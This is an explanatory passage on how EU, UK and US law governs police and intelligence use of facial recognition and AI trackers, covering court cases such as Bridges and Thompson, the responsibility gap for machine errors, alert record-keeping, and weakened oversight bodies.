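The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, but it doesn't apply to AI used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers contractors as well as public agencies. If an intelligence service lends its face matching system to the police for an ordinary criminal case, the Act applies to that use because the system is no longer exclusively for national security.

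Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people or specific victims of crimes such as abduction; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack; and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes, including murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

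Even then, the country must first have passed a law allowing it. The police need permission from a court or an independent authority, which must limit when and where they search and whom they search for. In an emergency they can start without permission and apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the results if the court or authority refuses. Nobody may make a decision that has a harmful legal effect on a person based on the match alone. That resembles Detroit's requirement for independent evidence, though the EU rule doesn't specify what the other evidence must be.

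The ban covers live searches. Police have more freedom to check a face from recorded video against a database, though the Act classes such systems as *high-risk* and will generally require authorisation for a search targeting a suspect. The distinction is only partly convincing. Police can stop someone within seconds of a live search, which leaves little time to catch a mistake, but a search of last month's recordings can reveal more about where a person has been.

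The Act also bans basing a prediction that someone will commit a crime solely on a profile or personality traits. A score that combines a profile with verified facts about criminal activity can still be legal, so the word "solely" matters as much here as it did in the American framework.

High-risk systems include many of the trackers used in policing and border control. A tower that detects people crossing a border would qualify, even if it did not identify them. The supplier must design such a system for human oversight and state how accurate it is. The agency must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign trained people to oversee it. The Act originally applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for police and border systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Under the original text,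 systems that public authorities were already using did not have to comply until August 2030. A force should confirm which date applies to it before it buys a system.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a separate AI convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it. The convention requires its parties to manage AI's risks to human rights and offer remedies, but it comes into force only after five signatories ratify it. It also excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, as long as the activities respect international human rights law.

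The older European Convention on Human Rights constrains European intelligence services more than either AI text does. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights when police used facial recognition to identify him and then find him in the Moscow metro. National security can justify surveillance under the convention, but the government must show that the measure is lawful and necessary in a democratic society.

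### Police facial recognition in the United Kingdom

The UK isn't bound by the EU Act, and its police use live facial recognition under general powers and laws. Human rights law requires the intrusion to be lawful and proportionate. Data protection law requires police to show that processing people's faces is strictly necessary, and equality law requires them to consider whether the software discriminates.

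The Court of Appeal applied these rules to South Wales Police in 2020, in a case brought by Ed Bridges. It found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, but it didn't ban the technology. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Police now publish rules on watchlists and camera locations, and the Metropolitan Police's policy has survived a court challenge.

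From December 2025 to February 2026, the Home Office consulted on a dedicated law for facial recognition and similar technologies. A statute could settle whether an outside body must approve a watchlist, and for which crimes. Under general law, British judges can strike down a bad policy after the police have used it, whereas the EU requires an independent authority to approve each use in advance. The British approach is more flexible, but it depends on someone having the money and patience to sue.

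The armed forces have their own standards, and the wording differs between allies. The Cove, an Australian Army professional site, contrasts the American standard of "human judgment" with the "appropriate human oversight" that British defence policy has required since November 2024. Oversight could include watching a system without approving each action, so allies running a joint operation should agree on what the human will do rather than assume the two phrases mean the same thing.

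### One camera under three sets of rules

Suppose an agency puts a camera at a large railway station. Software compares every passer-by with 18,000 wanted people, most of them sought for offences such as theft, and officers stop anyone it flags. An intelligence service could also use the same camera to look for one terrorism suspect.

| Place | Police looking for 18,000 wanted people | Intelligence service looking for one terrorism suspect |
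|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal police: probably high-impact under M-25-21, so they need tests, an assessment and human oversight. City police: state and local rules. | In a national security system: NSPM-11, surveillance law and the agency's own rules. The government-wide AI policy isn't public. |
| European Union | Unlawful for ordinary theft. A narrower search for listed serious crimes needs a national law and independent approval. | Outside the AI Act if the purpose is exclusively national security. National law and human rights law still apply. |
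| United Kingdom | Allowed if the force's policy, watchlist and locations meet human rights, data protection and equality law. No judge approves it in advance. | Separate data protection rules for intelligence services, and possibly a bulk dataset warrant if the service keeps the data. |

The EU rules have the greatest effect in the police case. They would prevent the force from scanning anybody, even if it could show that 99 per cent of the camera's alerts were correct. The American federal rules would affect how the agency tests and supervises the camera, but they don't limit its use to serious crimes. In Britain the force would have to explain its watchlist and choice of station and check the software for bias, all points on which South Wales Police lost.

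The AI rules have little effect on the intelligence service in any of the three places. Most of the legal constraints on it come from older laws on surveillance and human rights. Those laws mainly address whether the service may watch people, and provide much less guidance on whether its software is accurate enough to justify a stop.

None of the three sets a legal maximum for false alerts. British police guidance suggests no more than one per 1,000 faces, which would still allow 500 at a station where half a million people pass the camera. A camera can therefore meet every rule that applies to it and still be a poor basis for stopping someone, so the agency must set the threshold based on its own test results and the harm a wrong stop would do.

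The agency also has to watch for when a system comes under different legal rules. Suppose the intelligence service finds its suspect and offers the camera to the police for the rest of the year. The software is the same, but in the EU the police would need a national law and independent approval before scanning any more faces. The police should therefore write their own tasking and obtain that approval before anyone switches the camera back on.

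## Keeping someone answerable for errors

On 23 February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist, according to the press summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Officers held Thompson for 30 minutes despite his identity documents.

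Everyone involved could offer a defence, and if all the defences are true, nobody has to answer for the half hour an innocent man lost. The official who set the task could say that the brother belonged on the watchlist, the supplier that brothers look alike, and the tester that the false alert rate was as low as promised. The reviewer who compared the two pictures could say that they seemed to show the same man, and the commander that officers had to check a confirmed alert.

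### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think learning machines make this outcome unavoidable. The original argument, in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. The operator answers for what the machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for its defects.

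A machine that learns has no complete specification. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that its programmer can't interpret, and if it keeps learning after deployment, its behaviour also depends on what it encounters. Neither the programmer nor the operator can then predict a particular mistake. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

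One of Matthias's examples, which resembles a threat tracker, is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers accept extra false positives so that it will miss fewer cancers. Matthias argues that the programmer isn't to blame when the program wrongly diagnoses a healthy patient with cancer, provided everyone knew the program's limits. He also rejects the remedy of having an expert check each diagnosis, because nobody would need the program if an expert were available.

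That last point doesn't apply to most trackers. A tracker can reduce 10 million travellers to about 10,000 alerts, which people can check, even if imperfectly. The argument also moves too quickly from "nobody could have predicted this error" to "nobody is responsible for it". An official who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent for 10 million travellers knows the tracker will flag about 10,000 harmless people. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But the official still chose that number of errors over a smaller one, and can be asked to defend the choice.

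In Thompson's case, the gap in responsibility covers the false match at most. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the software would confuse these two brothers, but the officers themselves decided what to do after they saw his documents.

The gap would be wider if a tracker retrained itself every night on officers' decisions, because nobody would have tested the version that flagged him. An agency can avoid this by using fixed versions and testing each one before deploying it.

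### Whether command responsibility closes the gap

Militaries usually reply that there is no gap in responsibility, because commanders answer for everything their units do, including what they do with machines. NSPM-11 takes this approach by making commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use.

The legal doctrine of command responsibility is narrower than this. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under his control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps. An honest misidentification usually isn't a crime, so the doctrine would not apply to Thompson's stop.

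The everyday version does better because it gives Thompson a senior officer who has to explain the stop and change the instructions that led to it. But that officer first has to learn that something went wrong, and an agency head responsible for 10,000 false alerts a year will look into very few of them.

Command responsibility works only if the people below the commander have specific duties that an investigator can check. The official who sets the task should answer for the question they posed and the error rates they accepted. The supplier should answer for faults and changes it didn't disclose, and the tester for whether the test resembled real use. The reviewer should answer for checking what was on the screen, and the commander for what officers did next. The agency should compensate the person harmed by an error even if everyone did their duty. Matthias notes that societies already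 use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

### The record of an alert

To find out who neglected a duty, an investigator needs a record made at the time. The table applies one to Thompson's stop.

| Item | Question it answers | What it would contain for Thompson |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking | Was the agency entitled to look for this person here? | Why his brother was on the watchlist, and who approved the deployment |
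| Data and model version | What did the software compare, and which software was it? | The brother's photograph, its age, and the version in use |
| Score | How strong was the match? | The similarity score |
| Threshold | Would a different setting have prevented the alert? | The setting that day, and who chose it |
| What the reviewer saw | Could the reviewer have noticed the mistake? | Both pictures as they appeared on the screen, and how long the reviewer looked |
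| Decision | Who chose to act, and on what other evidence? | The officers' reasons for holding him after seeing his documents |
| Outcome | Was the alert right, and what harm did it do? | A false match, a 30-minute stop and a threat of arrest |

The items are most useful together. If Thompson's score was barely above the threshold, the agency should reconsider the threshold. If his score was far above it, he would have been flagged at any sensible threshold, and the investigator should concentrate on the reviewer and the officers.

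A language model needs a fuller record, which includes its answer, every search it ran and every document it retrieved. Investigators can't count on recreating the answer by asking again, because a model may answer the same question differently the second time, as Just Security points out. US intelligence standards already require finished reports to list their sources so that readers can check them. Just Security doubts that language models can meet these standards, since they generate text from statistical patterns. The problem is serious when a model answers from its training data. When it searches stored reports, the agency can at least log which ones it retrieved, even if nobody can tell how each one affected the answer.

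The outcome is the hardest item to fill in, because agencies often can't tell whether an alert was right. In those cases, staff should record "unknown", and the agency shouldn't count the alert as a success. Auditors can check whether staff are keeping proper records by reading a random sample.

### Bridges and the missing denominator

*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a ruling by the Court of Appeal, shows how hard it is to judge a system when its operators haven't kept the right information. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said that police cameras had scanned his face in a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in 2018. He objected to the discretion officers had and argued that the force had never properly checked its software for bias.

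A police officer reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. He found no sign of racial bias, because 98 per cent of the people correctly identified and 98.5 per cent of those wrongly identified were white. But the court pointed out that nobody knew the ethnicity of everyone who had walked past.

Comparing false alert rates between groups requires knowing how many people in each group were scanned. About three of the 208 false alerts involved people who weren't white. Suppose, for illustration, that the cameras scanned 100,000 people. If 5,000 of them weren't white, their false alert rate was 0.06 per cent, compared with 0.22 per cent for white people. If only 500 weren't white, their rate was 0.6 per cent, nearly three times the white rate.

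The force couldn't supply the missing figure because it immediately deleted the data of anyone who didn't trigger an alert. That deletion protects privacy, and checking for bias wouldn't be a good enough reason to keep half a million faces. A force can instead test the software on volunteers, as British police did in 2022.

The force's rules for alerts are harder to defend. It deleted the pictures within 24 hours and the report of the match after 31 days. Someone who complained two months after a wrongful stop would have found little evidence left. People generally have a year to bring a claim under the UK's Human Rights Act, so police should keep the record of any alert they act on for at least that long, and open it only for complaints and audits.

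An officer checked every match, which reassured the lower court but not the Court of Appeal, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify strangers. The supplier had refused to reveal details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges thought the refusal might be understandable but held that it didn't excuse the force, which can't pass its duty to consider discrimination to anyone else. An agency therefore can't use a supplier's secrecy as its defence, which is another reason to secure test access in the contract.

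Bridges won a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, but lost his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. The effect on him was negligible, and the court held that scanning many other people too did not give that effect more weight. It held this because he had challenged two particular deployments, and it left open whether a challenge to a general policy would be treated differently. Even so, a lawsuit about one person's treatment is a poor way to assess small harms to hundreds of thousands of people.

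Thompson's case shows another limit, since the High Court decided whether the Metropolitan Police's policy was clear enough to be lawful, not whether officers should have let him go sooner. It dismissed his challenge in April 2026, finding that the policy's rules on watchlists and locations were much clearer than those in *Bridges*. His claim didn't allege that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty, and it concerned a version that the force adopted more than six months after his stop.

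### American watchdogs in late 2026

Bridges and Thompson could sue because police use these cameras openly. When surveillance is secret, the public depends on watchdogs with access to the records.

Large US agencies have inspectors general, who can examine internal records and report to Congress. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate those who had sued. The offices still do useful work, such as the audit of biometric security at DHS. In support of Section 702, a briefing from the Senate Republican Leader (2026) quotes a newspaper editorial saying that recent reforms "appear to be working", based on an October 2025 report by the Justice Department's inspector general. There is no public evidence that the dismissals softened that report, but the risk of sudden dismissal gives inspectors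 general a reason to be cautious.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is in worse condition. It reviews how counterterrorism programmes affect Americans' rights, and by law it should have a full-time chair and four other members, according to PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. In January 2025 the White House removed three members, leaving only Beth Williams, who serves part-time, EPIC (2025) reported. In May a judge ruled that two of the removals were illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). But the board still lacked a quorum in September 2025, according to PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and its 2026 announcements name no member except Williams.

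Without a quorum, the board can't issue reports. Tech Policy Press's *Watching the Watchers* gives the example of the board's study of facial recognition at airports, which had taken several years. The staff can still publish reports, including critical ones. PCLOB's *Events and Press* page lists a 2026 staff report which found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and had little effect on where resources went. Another staff report found that Section 702 was valuable and that reforms to it were helping privacy. Williams also wrote an article urging Congress to renew the law. The staff may well be right, but a full board would have had members who could publish a dissent.

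In a March 2026 ruling, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court objected to filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons or records, according to WIRED's reporting, summarised in *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026). Demand Progress, a campaign group, says the government kept no audit trail of these searches. If so, even the court can't establish how many of them were improper.

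The ruling is still secret. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) notes that the government often publishes such opinions, with redactions, several months after the court issues them. But the government's own 180-day deadline passed on 13 September, and the ruling was 72 days overdue when EPIC sued for it, according to PPC Land's *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*. Laperruque's *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (2026) argues that the administration is breaking the law to hide its own misconduct.

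Congressional committees have had little more success. Wyden (2026) says that the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee asked the administration to publish the ruling by 15 May, and that it refused. He then described the ruling in a classified letter that senators could read in a secure office before they voted. Senators could learn what the court had found, but they couldn't explain it to voters. In November, intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

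The episode supports part of what each side says. The court noticed the filters, which is evidence that the programme has real oversight. In an April speech, Wyden (2026) complained that the government used to work with the court to fix such problems but was now appealing instead. The government is entitled to appeal, but while the ruling and the appeal stay secret, the public can't tell whether anyone has fixed the problem.

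### The British commissioner and tribunal

In the United Kingdom, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the approval of warrants, inspects the intelligence agencies and publishes an annual report. The commissioner must tell people about an agency's error only if the error was serious and telling them is in the public interest. An error counts as serious only if it caused significant prejudice or harm. A breach of someone's human rights isn't enough by itself.

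This rule would rarely help someone whom a tracker wrongly flagged. Suppose an analyst with a valid warrant reads a harmless woman's messages for a week because of a false alert. The agency has followed the law, so there may have been no error under the Act. The commissioner should count false alerts as a separate category, even when every step was lawful.

Anyone who suspects surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can examine secret records. The complainant doesn't have to prove that an agency was watching. In 2023, two campaign groups won a ruling from the tribunal that MI5 had unlawfully held people's data for years. But someone who loses usually learns only that the tribunal didn't find in their favour, which could mean that nobody was watching or that the surveillance was lawful. Privacy International says that UK agencies use AI almost entirely in secret,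 so few people will have a specific reason to complain.

### People who never learn they were flagged

Watchlist appeals help people who can see that something is wrong, such as travellers who are refused boarding or repeatedly questioned. In the United States, these travellers can apply to a Department of Homeland Security redress programme. Since 2015, after a court found the earlier process unconstitutional, the government has told US citizens and permanent residents who apply whether they are on the no-fly list. It sometimes gives them a summary of the reasons. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit even though the government had taken him off the list, because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back on for the same reasons.

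A tracker can repeat a mistake more easily than an official can. If it flags a woman because a clerk mistyped her phone number, clearing her won't stop the next alert unless the agency also corrects the number.

US prosecutors must notify defendants before using evidence "obtained or derived from" Section 702 surveillance. In 2012 government lawyers assured the Supreme Court that defendants would get this notice, but none did until October 2013. Trackers make the rule easier to avoid. If an alert leads a detective to a suspect and the detective then collects other evidence, prosecutors may argue that the alert played no part in the case. They should have to disclose any alert that started the investigation, as Detroit police must disclose face matches when they ask for a warrant.

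People who are never charged have fewer options. The digital-rights group EFF, in an article republished on Techdirt's section 702 page, points out that they won't know about the surveillance and have few ways to find out. A lawsuit based on suspicion may fail for lack of proof. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and a court may then dismiss the case.

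When evidence is secret, British courts sometimes use *special advocates*, lawyers with security clearance who see the evidence and argue for the person affected, but generally can't discuss it with that person afterwards. This is much better than having nobody challenge the evidence, but the advocate can miss a simple fact. A special advocate who saw Thompson's match might never have learned that Thompson had a brother. Advocates should ask the person about relatives, shared phones and similar names before they see the secret file.

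People can't challenge a secret inquiry they don't know about, so somebody has to look for mistakes without waiting for a complaint. Suppose alerts lead an agency to open 1,000 secret inquiries a year. An auditor could review a random 100 and check whether each alert was wrong and what the agency did as a result. If four of those inquiries were wrongful, the estimate for the year would be about 40, though the true number could easily be 15 or 90.

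The agency could also notify people some years after it closes an inquiry into them without finding a threat. Some of them may be real plotters whom it failed to recognise, so an independent official with a security clearance should be able to delay a notice, but should have to give a reason each time.

### What agencies can safely publish

Agencies have good reasons to keep secret a system's particular weaknesses and who is on a watchlist. A smuggler who knows that a tower performs badly in fog will wait for fog, and a plotter who learns that he isn't on a watchlist knows that he can travel. These reasons don't justify hiding how many alerts a system produces or how many are wrong.

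The Metropolitan Police publishes the match threshold, watchlist sizes and false alerts for its facial recognition cameras, and still made about 1,500 arrests in the period its 2026 record covers. This shows that publishing error figures needn't make a tracker useless. Intelligence agencies may not be able to publish as much, because the police cameras are meant to be visible and a foreign spy will study such a record more carefully than a shoplifter would.

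Public inventories are the easiest proposal to accept, because an agency can state that it uses software to rank travellers, and under which law, without naming the data that raises someone's score. For classified systems, it could publish how many it has of each type. But an inventory can't show whether a system works. Just Security calls on Congress to make agencies disclose how their language models are trained, how they perform and how they affect Americans. Agencies could publish most of the information about effects and overall performance, but they should give details of the training data to auditors, because those details might reveal sources.

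An annual error report for the traveller tracker might list 10,090 alerts, 90 confirmed threats, and the number of harmless people officials questioned (600) and detained (50). Legislators could use these totals to ask whether the detentions were justified, and publishing them would give a plotter little help. The miss rate in fog or for a particular route should stay secret. If a system looks for only a handful of people, even its totals could reveal an operation, so the agency could publish ranges or delay publication by a few years.

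Auditors with security clearances should see the rest. New Zealand's inspector-general has published a review of how the country's two intelligence agencies use AI, so such an audit doesn't need to be entirely secret. The auditors should be able to take records directly from the system, because an office that selects its own records can leave out the worst ones. They also need staff who can test the system with planted cases, and protection from dismissal by the officials they criticise.

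Reviewers also need a way to make the agency publish their findings. The law required the government to release the surveillance court's March ruling, but nothing happened when the deadline passed. Congress could require an agency to stop using a disputed tool until it publishes the ruling or an unclassified summary. Analysts could still use the ordinary search system, which records who searched and why.
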